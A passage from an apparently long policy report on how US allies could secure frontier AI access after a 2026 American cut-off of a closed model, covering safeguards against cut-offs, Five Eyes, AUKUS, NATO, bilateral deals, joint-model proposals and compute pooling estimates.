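The gallium row assumes that losing the supply would cost American industry $1 billion and that Washington sees a 30% chance of the ally stopping shipments, which adds $300 million to the expected cost. If Washington put the chance below 10%, the promise would fail again. This is a problem for Merchant's approach, because Washington may well put it that low for an ally that has ruled out withholding anything. Washington would still lose the ally's future cooperation, as Merchant could reply, but officials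 in a hurry may give little weight to a loss that comes years later.

A stored model makes a cut-off less useful as leverage. If the ally can keep its hospitals and ministries running, it might give in only 20% of the time. Unlike the safeguards that follow, this one needs no American consent.

A notice period gives agencies time to move essential work to another model, whereas Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice in June. In the example, notice lowers the chance of giving in to 40%. But a government prepared to break the main promise may ignore the notice clause too, and an emergency exception, which Washington would surely demand, could cover most of the cases an ally worries about.

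Businesses use escrow for ordinary software, with a third party holding a copy and handing it over if the supplier fails. For a closed model, the third party would hold the weights and release them to the ally if the service stopped. The ally would then have little reason to give in, and the developer would lose exclusive control of its weights, valued at $200 million in the example. The copy would have to be held outside the United States by someone who doesn't have to obey American orders. Washington might not let the weights leave on those terms, and a developer would worry about theft. Escrow would be easier to negotiate for an older model than for the newest one.

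The officials who order a cut-off don't bear all its costs, because the lost sales fall on companies. If officials counted only half of those sales, the cost of a cut-off with no safeguard would drop to $350 million. In that case, 90 days' notice would no longer be enough, but the stored model still would be.

The calculation is very different if Washington is acting out of fear, as it said it was in June. Suppose officials expect foreign users of a dangerous model to cause $5 billion of damage. No safeguard in the table comes close to outweighing that. But if the ally's vetted users account for only 2% of the danger, cutting them off prevents $100 million of damage, which is less than the cutoff costs. This is the best argument for the exemption from export controls that Merchant wants. The exemption would work only if the developer could reliably recognise exempt users, which Anthropic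 could not do in June.

### The case for integration, and its one-sidedness

Leicht argues that allies should tie themselves more closely to American AI, provided they have something to trade. In this view, shared values no longer protect an alliance from changes in national politics, and mutual need would be a steadier basis. Allies would supply chipmaking equipment, minerals and advanced manufacturing in exchange for frontier AI. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more generous, since it might also hesitate to export its best models without getting something in return. The arrangement would also be easier for allied governments to justify to their own voters. Germans, for example, would probably rather support industries their country is already good at than pay for a late attempt at a frontier model.

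A second essay, Leicht's *Import Imperatives*, works out what the contracts should contain and distinguishes three risks. The first is that a supplier raises its prices, and the remedy is software that lets users such as hospitals switch models easily. The second is that it rations its service when chips are scarce. An importer can soften this by buying from data centres in several countries and building some of its own. The third is that the supplier cuts the importer off completely, for which Leicht recommends secure national computers for the most sensitive work and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a shared fallback. Leicht argues that preparing the whole economy for a cut-off would ruin the economy before a cut-off happened.

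Leicht adds that nobody can stockpile AI capability. That is true of the newest closed models, but the hospital agency's stored open-weight model is a stockpile for the tasks it can do.

Dependence may not stay mutual. Leicht concedes that the United States is trying to build at home the capacities it wants from its allies. If it succeeds, an ally's leverage will shrink just as its hospitals and companies rely more on American models. In the example above, the $300 million that gallium added to the cost of a cut-off would disappear, while the chance of the ally giving in might rise from 60% to 90%. Washington would then expect to gain $900 million at a cost of $500 million. Mineral deposits are harder to relocate than factories, so Australia may keep its leverage longer than the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

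The United States already applies its rules unevenly. It decided to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a 25% fee while pressing its partners to coordinate their export controls. CEPA's *Pax Silica* quotes the policy analyst Pablo Chavez, who calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* divides countries in the American system into allies that help build the technology and clients that can only buy it.

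An uneven bargain can still be worth making, because an ally that refuses American models loses their benefits immediately to avoid losing them later. But the ally's bargaining position is probably strongest now, before its economy depends on the models and American replacements for its exports are ready. It should ask for the exemption and the notice period early, and keep paying for the fallback after it gets both.

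### What GPS and Galileo suggest

European governments once faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The United States has offered the civilian GPS signal free to the world since the 1980s. In 1994 it told the United Nations' aviation agency that it expected to give at least six years' notice before ending the service, far longer than any AI developer offers. But that assurance did not limit the US military's power to degrade or deny the signal.

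The EU approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, despite objections from the Pentagon. The EU wanted a guaranteed signal, civilian control and work for European industry. The original estimate was a little over €3 billion, with private investors paying much of it, but the private consortium collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the funding. By the time Galileo began its first services in December 2016, about eight years late, it had cost around €10 billion, somewhat more than the 100,000-chip cluster priced earlier. The EU and the US had agreed in 2004 to make their signals compatible, and in 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo may have encouraged that decision, though the Americans also had other reasons.

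The comparison with AI is weakest on the cost of keeping up. Galileo can locate a ship as well as GPS can, and it would remain useful if GPS improved a little. Europe would have to pay for new training runs indefinitely to keep an AI equivalent useful.

A cut-off can also target one country more precisely with AI than with GPS. Every receiver in a region picks up the same GPS signal, so denying it to one country tends to affect its neighbours and anyone else nearby. An AI developer can close one country's accounts and use the freed chips for other customers. But the developer would lose that country's subscription revenue, which GPS does not earn, so it has reason to lobby against an order to cut off an ally.

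A country that helps build a system with allies can still be excluded from it. Britain helped pay for Galileo, but when it left the EU it lost access to the encrypted signal meant for governments and armed forces. It considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of up to £5 billion, and dropped the plan in 2020.

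## What Five Eyes, AUKUS and NATO could share

Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted signal when it left the European Union. Access to frontier AI through Five Eyes, AUKUS or NATO would also depend on membership. The United States belongs to all three, so none of them protects a member against an order from the US government. Through them, governments can share what they already own and, in a few cases, buy things together.

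| | Five Eyes | AUKUS | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Australia, Britain, United States | 32 countries in Europe and North America |
| Legal basis | A 1946 intelligence agreement and its successors | A political declaration of 2021, with a treaty for submarines only | A treaty of 1949 |
| What it shares now | Intercepted communications, analysis, cyber warnings | Submarine technology, defence trials, licence-free arms trade | Plans, headquarters, networks, some jointly owned equipment |
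| Compute | No obvious route | Possible under a new agreement | Possible among willing members |
| Model weights | Only those a government owns | Small military models already | Only for NATO's own use |
| Access to closed models | None | None | For NATO bodies, by contract |
| Test results | Well suited | Possible for defence systems | Slow among 32 members |

### Five Eyes and the rules of intelligence sharing

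Five Eyes grew out of the UKUSA agreement, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 and which the other three countries had joined by 1956. It covers signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and analysts' interpretations of them. Under the original text, the two sides share this intelligence without restriction unless they agree on an exclusion, but either may withhold methods and techniques when its special interests require it, after telling the other. A country that receives a secret needs the originator's permission to pass it on.

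If an agency used a frontier model to sift intercepts, the model would probably count as a method, so the United States could withhold it without breaching the agreement. Ownership is a simpler obstacle, because governments own the intelligence they exchange whereas Anthropic owns Mythos. The US National Security Agency (NSA) therefore has no right to give Britain the model's weights.

The agencies could still share what a model finds. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NSA has been testing Mythos for both cyber defence and espionage, and that in one government test Mythos found flaws in classified American systems within hours. If British departments run the same software, a warning from the NSA would let them fix the flaws without access to the model. But an agency that also spies may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. American teams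 are also unlikely to search software that only British departments run.

On 22 June 2026, ten days into the cut-off, the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies jointly warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the five steps they recommended: expose fewer systems, install updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and rehearse for incidents. They also told organisations to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier. The US government was then barring citizens of the other four countries from the best model for finding them. Those countries could still follow the five steps, because none requires a frontier model.

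The June order made no exception for Five Eyes. When the Commerce Department relaxed it on 26 June, more than 100 American companies and institutions were the first to benefit, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

Closeness to Washington has helped Britain a little. Stanciuc names Britain among the few countries that could evaluate Mythos early on. But that access also depended on Anthropic, which in September reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

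Five Eyes is best suited to sharing test results. Merchant proposes that its members jointly test major open models for cyber risk and combine the findings with intelligence about hostile states. Much of that intelligence is secret, so a wider group could not do the work. The same five countries also run the Technical Cooperation Program, a forum that has coordinated classified defence research for decades. It looks better suited to joint work on models than the Five Eyes agreement, which is about intercepts. Neither arrangement has a common budget for buying chips.

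### AUKUS and licence-free defence trade

AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I is a treaty-based plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers AI and autonomy, quantum technology, undersea systems, hypersonic missiles and several other fields. It has no treaty of its own, so its projects rely on older defence agreements among the three member countries.

The AUKUS partners have already moved model weights between countries under Pillar II. In a British trial in April 2023, a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles searched for military targets. Engineers retrained the target-recognition models while the drones were flying and exchanged them between the three countries' systems. Later that year the partners announced common algorithms for their P-8A patrol aircraft, so that each country could process data from the others' sonobuoys (floating sensors that listen for submarines).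 The defence ministries controlled these specialised models, and no commercial developer had to hand over its main product.

The AUKUS countries also have a precedent for sharing facilities. Their 2024 agreement on hypersonic missiles draws on their combined funding, test facilities and experience (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia*). A similar agreement could in principle reserve time on a shared computer.

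AUKUS's most useful contribution to AI is probably its defence-trade exemption. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to exchange most military goods, software and technical data without an American licence. Both sender and recipient must be on a list of authorised users, the transfer must stay within the three countries, and a separate list excludes the most sensitive technologies. The exemption also applies only to the State Department's arms-export rules, whereas the June order came from the Commerce Department under a different law.

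Commerce had also dropped many licence requirements for Australia and Britain in 2024, but an "is-informed" letter creates a new requirement for whatever it names. An Australian arms company on the authorised list therefore lost access to Fable on the same evening as everyone else. Merchant's proposed exemption for AI models would fill this gap if Washington agreed that the exemption also limited the Commerce Department's emergency powers.

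Assessments of Pillar II's results have been fairly reserved. Edel's *AUKUS Turns Five* (2026) credits the partnership with a framework for deterrence but says it has yet to prove itself under pressure. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published in December by the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that Pillar II has set up important mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation, and expects governments to judge it on whether it delivers.

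### The Genesis Mission proposal

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the supercomputers of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, argues that these are the computers AUKUS Pillar II lacks. AUKUS has no channel for asking to use them, because Pillar II is a defence programme and the machines belong to the Energy Department.

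The order describes in detail how American companies can work with the laboratories, but it offers international partners collaboration only "to the extent appropriate". In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Sofi writes that all 24 are American, which is very nearly right, although the parent company of Accenture, which is on the list, is legally based in Ireland. The list, published in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, includes no allied government or laboratory.

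Sofi's remedy is to give AUKUS partners the same kind of contract that American industry gets, a cooperative research and development agreement. A federal laboratory contributes staff, equipment or computer time, the partner contributes staff and often money, and the agreement specifies who owns the results. American law already allows laboratories to sign these agreements with foreign partners, though a laboratory must consider whether the partner's country gives American organisations similar opportunities.

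The proposal has three levels of access. Projects in agreed priority fields, such as quantum computing and autonomous systems, would get advance approval. Officials would review exploratory research case by case, and Congress would be notified of very large allocations. Australia and Britain would each keep ownership of models trained on their own defence data, with technical safeguards against American access. Washington could monitor how partners used the results, forbid transfers to others and end the agreement.

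Three months after the article appeared, the US Energy Department signed an agreement of roughly this kind with Japan, which is outside AUKUS. Japan became the first international partner on 4 June 2026, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Each government plans to spend $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and advanced materials, with access to the department's supercomputers and Japan's Fugaku. Britain has a much narrower arrangement, a memorandum on fusion that a US Energy Department laboratory signed with the UK Atomic Energy Authority on 25 June, during the cut-off (S&P Global, 2026).

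By its first anniversary on 24 November, the Genesis Mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions and its first new AI supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). No public agreement appears to give Britain or Australia what Japan received.

The Japanese agreement supports Sofi's claim that the obstacle is political, not technical. It is also evidence against the view that the programme is closed to allies. Japan gained entry with money and a large machine of its own, and Australia could afford a similar contribution, since $500 million is about a sixth of the price of the proposed AI factories. But Japan's projects are civilian science, and a joint team studying fusion doesn't need the secure compartments and arms-export permissions that a submarine project would.

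Sofi probably overstates how much the allies depend on these particular machines. The article says that defence models need computing measured in exaflops (10<sup>18</sup> operations a second), which only a few facilities have. But Isambard-AI reaches several exaflops at the precision common in AI training, and SK Telecom's group trained its large model on about 1,500 chips. Britain and Australia lack a machine of that size that can hold secret data. Access to Genesis would give their scientists more research capacity but would not help in a cut-off, because the computers are in American laboratories and the proposed terms allow Washington to end the arrangement.

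### NATO's duties, purchases and money

Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty requires members to maintain their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack through "self-help and mutual aid". NATO has turned this obligation into seven baseline requirements for national resilience, including continuity of government, energy supplies and civil communications. An ally could reasonably treat a fallback AI model for essential public services as part of continuity of government. NATO sets the requirements and reviews progress, but it can't compel members to buy chips.

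NATO bodies already buy AI. In 2025 the alliance's operational headquarters bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data for commanders. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's networks, ordered an "air-gapped" cloud from Google, one with no connection to the internet. NCIA also gives NATO's core institutions OpenAI's cybersecurity models, and usage has reached 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That would cover 3,000 attempts at the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 tests, if each used the maximum of 100 million tokens.

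At an exercise in Tallinn in early November, operators used OpenAI's tools to build and deploy AI agents for cyber operations, according to Tucker's *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (2026) and other reports. OpenAI has also given access to ENISA, the cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, all of which now have fixes. In a related European review that used several companies' models on 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws.

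NATO can arrange access to closed models, but only for its own institutions, and with no better protection than other customers have. If OpenAI serves these models from its own machines, as it does for most customers, an order like the June one would cut off NATO's access at once. Being an international organisation wouldn't protect NATO, because American export law treats such organisations as foreign and its staff come from 32 countries. The air-gapped cloud should keep working for a while without Google, much as Isambard-AI would without its suppliers.

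NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted the June controls. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* has one sentence on the subject: "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." It doesn't name suppliers, mention Article 3 or promise any member access to a model. The argument over Mythos remained informal, as Stanciuc had predicted. According to a commentary by the Istanbul Policy Center (2026), the actionable decisions had yet to come.

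The NCIA contracts are the clearest public sign since then of what "adopting" means, and they deepen NATO's dependence on American suppliers. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues against this dependence because European forces may one day have to use advanced models without the United States. It also argues that American policy now puts speed ahead of the principles of responsible military AI that the allies had agreed, so a system built to American standards might not meet European ones. The brief recommends that Europeans build their own AI ecosystem, from research to deployment, which would take far longer than renting from OpenAI.

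#### What NATO could fund

NATO has two innovation bodies, both with small budgets compared with the cost of compute. DIANA, its accelerator, gives start-ups grants, advice and access to test sites. The NATO Innovation Fund invests €1 billion on behalf of 24 members, not including the United States, Canada or France. It has invested in Fractile, a British chip designer. If Fractile's chips work, the fund may do more for allied compute than would be expected from a fund of its size.

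A larger source of money is NATO members' 2025 spending pledge. By 2035 they are to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence and another 1.5% on critical infrastructure, cyber defence, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry, with a review in 2029, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *NATO vows defense spending boost, names Türkiye next summit host*. A data centre that runs essential public services fits the 1.5% category well, and a research computer could count as innovation.

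Norway's economy is worth about $500 billion a year, so 1.5% is $7.5 billion a year, nearly the price of the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. The much smaller fallback priced for Australia, with a hundred copies of a very large model, would cost less than 1% of that $7.5 billion.

Being eligible under the pledge doesn't guarantee new money for compute, though. Members have wide freedom over what they count, and some Italian politicians wanted to include a bridge to Sicily. A finance ministry can meet much of the target by relabelling roads, ports and police radios it would have paid for anyway. Debt will also limit new spending. Janes notes that government debt in the EU reached 81.7% of GDP in 2025 and that interest payments are likely to crowd out other spending. The pledge's main effect may be to help ministers who already want compute persuade their treasuries to fund it.

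NATO also has a good model for sharing equipment. Several European members, without the United States, pay for a fleet of tanker aircraft that NATO owns, and each buys the flying hours it needs. NATO's *Multinational capability cooperation* presents such joint schemes as a way for allies to acquire capabilities more cheaply. Members could own a data centre on the same terms and buy GPU hours, with a reserve for emergencies. It would still need American chips, but if a European company ran it, the US government would have nobody on site to give orders to.

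### An Australian team on an American classified cluster

Suppose eight Australian defence scientists want to use a closed American model to help analyse sonar recordings from Australian submarines. Australia has no classified machine large enough, so they ask to use one at an American national laboratory, which requires seven permissions.

| Step | Who must agree | Position today |
|---|---|---|
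| Reserve computer time | US Energy Department, probably with a Pentagon sponsor | No standing arrangement for AUKUS partners |
| Release the recordings | Australian Department of Defence | Possible, except for material reserved for Australians |
| Clear the people | Australian and American vetting authorities | Each scientist goes through vetting twice |
| Install the model | The developer | American laboratories have done it under their own contracts |
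| Let Australians use it | Commerce or State Department | Depends on what the team does with the model |
| Connect the team | The cluster's security officials | Needs a separate compartment for Australian data |
| Take the results home | The developer and the State Department | No agreed route for a modified closed model |

The request would stall almost immediately over computer time. The Australians could find a sympathetic laboratory, but they would have to negotiate from scratch how much computer time they get, how their data is handled and who owns the results. Sofi's proposed agreement would remove this obstacle for a class of projects.

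The team next needs security clearances. Sofi reports that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's, so a scientist whom Australia has already cleared for submarine secrets has to apply again for a US clearance. The process takes longer for anyone who has family in a country of concern or has studied there. If two of the eight fail or give up, the team may lose the people who understand the recordings.

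Installing the model looks feasible. Los Alamos National Laboratory has run OpenAI models on a classified supercomputer since 2025, so at least one developer is willing to put its weights on a secure government machine. The contract would have to cover foreign users, and the developer might set its own limits on military work.

Which export rules apply then depends on what the scientists do with the model. If they use the standard commercial model to write analysis software, Commerce's rules apply and an Australian normally needs no licence, unless another letter like the June one arrives. If they train the model further on sonar data for use in a weapon system, the result probably becomes a military item under the State Department's rules. The AUKUS exemption could then cover a transfer between authorised users. But submarine acoustics is among the most closely guarded naval technologies,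 so the team would have to check the list of exclusions before relying on the exemption.

The Genesis proposal doesn't deal with the hardest obstacle, which is who keeps the model when the project ends. Sofi would let Australia keep any model trained on Australian data. That works for a model the team trains from scratch or builds on open weights. But a modified closed model still consists almost entirely of the developer's weights, and the developer won't give Australia those weights just because an Australian dataset changed them slightly. The team could perhaps keep its changes as a small separate file, but that file is useless without the original model, so the scientists might finish a year's work with a report and no working system.

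Moving the project to a British cluster would avoid the Energy Department but require British permissions. The top-secret platform that Amazon will operate in Australia from 2027 looks better, because the team would need neither foreign clearances nor a foreign laboratory's time. The team would still need the developer's consent, and Merchant points out that each new version of a closed model must be transferred separately, so the installed copy falls further and further behind.

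The scientists could also start with an American open-weight model. At one byte per weight, Reflection AI's Beam would fit on seven H100s in a secure room in Adelaide. No foreign official would have to approve its use, and Australia would keep whatever the team made. For sonar, the quality of the recordings may matter more than having the newest general-purpose model, so the team might lose little by using Beam, though a team looking for unknown software flaws would lose more.

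### Small groups and the countries they leave out

Small groups keep secrets more easily than large ones. Every extra country that holds a model's weights adds buildings, staff and networks from which a spy could steal them. The five agencies in Five Eyes, which have exchanged intercepts for seventy years, can also agree on a classified test faster than NATO's 32 governments can.

Five Eyes grew out of the Second World War, NATO out of the Cold War and AUKUS out of a plan to supply Australia with submarines, and their membership fits the AI supply chain poorly. Japan and South Korea belong to none of the three, though South Korean companies make much of the memory in AI chips and Japan supplies essential chipmaking materials and equipment. France, Germany and the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, are in NATO but not in Five Eyes or AUKUS. A compute pool limited to Five Eyes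 would exclude most of the allies with bargaining power.

The AUKUS governments partly recognised this in 2024, when they said they were considering Japan for Pillar II projects. Adding countries one project at a time seems sensible. Sharing the results of a classified cyber test among five governments makes sense even if Japan and France get only a summary. The useful members of a shared data centre project are those with money, electricity and a company to run it, whether or not they exchange intercepts.

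Sharing compute through military alliances also risks turning civilian compute into military compute. If a national supercomputer depends on defence money, the armed forces may claim computing time when hospitals need it most. Security rules could shut out foreign researchers, who make up a large part of many university AI groups. A data centre that makes an effective contribution to military operations can also become a lawful target in war. The strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates showed that commercial data centres can be attacked.

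The risk is a stronger reason to keep civilian and military systems on separate machines than to refuse defence funding. The hospital agency's fallback model needs so few chips that it can be housed in a different building from any targeting system. Research machines are harder to separate because nobody wants to pay for two. A defence ministry that helped pay for the next research machine would probably ask for emergency access to it, which hospitals don't have on Isambard-AI.

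### Bilateral agreements

Governments dissatisfied with the alliances have been making smaller agreements, and Britain has made several in a few months. In August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Zelenskyy signed a declaration that covers military AI (Stanciuc, *The UK and Ukraine have signed a declaration on AI-enabled military capabilities*, 2026). In September the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID) began a partnership with the Pentagon's AI office to protect critical infrastructure and build systems that both countries' forces can use in shared sea lanes and airspace (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

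The agreement with Norway goes furthest on compute. The two countries' AI ministers signed a statement of intent on 12 November (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The countries will explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads", trials of new AI chips from either country, defence work between RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI, and exchanges on testing.

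Britain and Norway have complementary strengths. Norway has plentiful hydroelectric power, while British data centres can wait years for a grid connection. Britain has a much larger testing institute and chip designers looking for customers. Two governments can settle details that would take NATO years to agree, and neither needs American permission for a Norwegian company to run an open-weight model for a British ministry. If a joint project uses American defence technology, however, American rules on passing it to a third country still apply, and Britain's AUKUS exemption does not cover Norway.

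The statement is also a very weak guarantee. The ministers commit only to explore these ideas, subject to available resources, and the text creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. "Commercial hosting" could mean an American cloud company with a site in Norway, which would again expose British workloads to US government orders. Even with a Norwegian operator, Norway could need the electricity or the chips for itself in a crisis, and Britain would have no legal claim to either. A binding follow-up would have to name the operator, reserve a number of chips, and set how much notice Norway must give before taking them back.

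## Building a frontier model jointly

Training a new frontier model together would take tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and governments would have to keep agreeing for years. By contrast, a Norwegian company could run an existing model for a British ministry under a short contract. Four published designs describe how allies might build a model jointly. They differ most on whether the United States should be a member and how much money is needed.

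### Four designs

*Blueprint*, a November 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers and money but are each too small to stay at the frontier alone. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, roughly as countries do at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. A few core sites would do most of the work. The memo doesn't name the members, and it leaves the founders to decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

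In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose that each country nominate one organisation, such as Mistral in France or a public laboratory in Spain. These organisations would share pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Each would then adapt the result to its own language, own its version and serve it from local data centres. Tan and colleagues think a $2 billion frontier model is the wrong place to begin. They would start much smaller, with a team of ten building a product on existing open models over three months. The team would need about 100,000 GPU hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in under a day. Public AI says in *An Airbus for AI* (2025) that it is already helping partners design the first steps.

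In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a joint project led by the United States. Allies would share the cost, American developers and chip companies would take part, and the first cluster would be in the United States. If the pilot worked, the partners would fund a larger cluster every year or two. The project might eventually get priority access to the best chips, which would leave private developers to join it or train smaller models.

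Leicht (2026) works out in *The Moonshot* what it would take to reach the frontier against American wishes. Leicht usually argues for closer ties with American AI, and wrote this essay just after the June shutdown. It can be read either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd.

| | Blueprint | Airbus for AI | US-led partnership | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, unnamed | Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and others | United States and allies in Europe, East Asia and Five Eyes | EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited |
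| Funding | Shared in proportion, partly in kind | Existing national AI budgets, later equity and purchase promises | Governments, companies and investors | $500 billion over four years, mostly from treasuries |
| Site | A few core sites | National laboratories and companies | United States | Several member countries |
| Chips | Members' machines, with some renting at first | Members' public machines | Bought a generation ahead | About 3 million from Nvidia |
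| Who holds the weights | Undecided | Each national organisation holds its own version | The project, and perhaps licensed bodies in each country | A company that member states own |
| Who may use the model | Members, perhaps in proportion to what they pay | The public, through national organisations | Members, with the United States first | Member governments and sensitive industries first |
| First step | Founders agree terms | Ten people for three months | Agree a pilot | Recruit about seven founders and form government teams |

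A hospital agency would be safest under the designs that keep the model weights in its own country. Belfield's design allows this but doesn't guarantee it. If the project only sold access from a cluster in Virginia, an order like the one in June could still cut the agency off.

Belfield's design is also the only one that starts with people who have recently trained a frontier model. But Belfield rates an allied project as less feasible than a private or purely American one, and the case for inviting allies has weakened since. That case rested partly on the expectation that costs would outgrow what companies would pay, and four American companies now plan to spend up to $740 billion in a single year.

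Leicht's budget is the most detailed.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying European and Canadian AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
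| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The largest item is believable, since three million chips would cost about $250 billion at the prices used for the 100,000-chip cluster, and Leicht adds a premium for inexperience and a tight market. The staff budget is less well supported. It allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but the stated salaries of $5 million to $8 million a year come to less than half that. The $80 billion is a guess about politics. Leicht calls the whole estimate rough, but an error of $100 billion either way wouldn't change the conclusion that no middle power could pay for this alone.

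### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of the four designs. The closest project is the European Future AI Lab, which Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes as a public-private venture to work on frontier models. It has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start in the second quarter of 2027. At the earlier prices, €1 billion pays for about two 100-day training runs on 100,000 chips, with nothing left for research. That sum is about 0.2% of Leicht's total, but it would be enough to repeat the previous year's leading run several times.

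Other European money is going to industrial AI projects. In September 2026, 19 EU countries launched one worth over €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). On 3 December, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European companies would work together on AI projects (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*). *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* (Kitson, 2026) describes these as several industrial initiatives, which suggests that the companies haven't agreed to build one frontier model.

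The gigafactories matter more because they would supply the machines. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven of them, two more than it first planned. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion in public money, including matching funds from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was firmly committed at that point and that the chips will be American. Even the full €30 billion would buy only about four sites of 100,000 current chips each, so building all seven would require smaller sites or more money.

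### How much compute allies could pool by 2027

Abecassis and colleagues argue that existing and planned machines would probably be enough to train frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. They assume five gigafactories will open by 2027. The table below tests their claim for the end of 2027, using a generous count of seven full-size sites.

| Step | Assumption | H100-equivalents left |
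|---|---|---|
| Everything planned | 79,000 in listed clusters across the G7 outside the United States, 50,000 in new public supercomputers, and seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each | 1,880,000 |
| Delay | No gigafactory opens by the end of 2027 | 129,000 |
| Existing users | Researchers and customers keep half | 65,000 |
| Scattered sites | Training across distant sites runs at half speed | 32,000 |

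The 79,000 in the first line comes from the *Blueprint*'s chart, which probably already includes Jupiter and Isambard-AI. The 50,000 is for two new European machines, Alice Recoque in France and LUMI-AI in Finland, and is a guess that each will be about as large as Jupiter. Each gigafactory chip counts as two and a half H100s, as in the earlier example. The total leaves out most chips that American cloud companies own in Europe, because the project couldn't rely on them in a dispute.

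Delay removes nearly all the benefit of building jointly. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building gigafactories. That same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them, according to Winter-Levy and two co-authors. Abilene's first phase was running about sixteen months after construction began. A gigafactory that started construction in January 2027 and kept to that schedule would open in May 2028, and most European projects take far longer.

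The last two discounts are less certain. Leicht would take public supercomputers from their current users, which would double the project's share but anger most of Europe's computational scientists. The speed penalty comes from an experiment Belfield cites, in which a small model trained 1.7 to 2.3 times more slowly when its computation was spread across sites. Abecassis and colleagues expect only a marginal advantage from concentrating the chips, and with newer methods they may well be right.

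With or without the two discounts, the training run would leave the project no compute for experiments. With both, a hundred-day run would reach about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a third of what xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025. Without either, the pool could train a model somewhat larger than Grok 4, but it would still be less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

All seven gigafactories might be open by the end of 2030. With the same discounts for users and distance, the pool would amount to about 470,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of what Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. Next-generation chips could roughly triple the pool, matching the capacity of Colossus 2 in late 2026.

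A single large site would be a better base. The one-gigawatt campus planned in France for 2028, with about 500,000 Nvidia chips, would hold more compute than the discounted gigafactories and avoid the losses from training across distant sites. But Mistral is already its intended user, and an Emirati state-backed fund is a partner in what looks like the same project, so the allies would have to buy access.

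The *Blueprint*'s cost projections also now look too low. It projected that the leading cluster of 2026 would cost $5.7 billion. At the prices used here, Colossus 2 would cost around $50 billion at its present size. The *Blueprint* also projected that the leading training run of 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, assuming that costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. With Epoch AI's newer rate of 3.5, the projected cost would be about $21 billion from the same starting point.

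### Researchers, data and know-how

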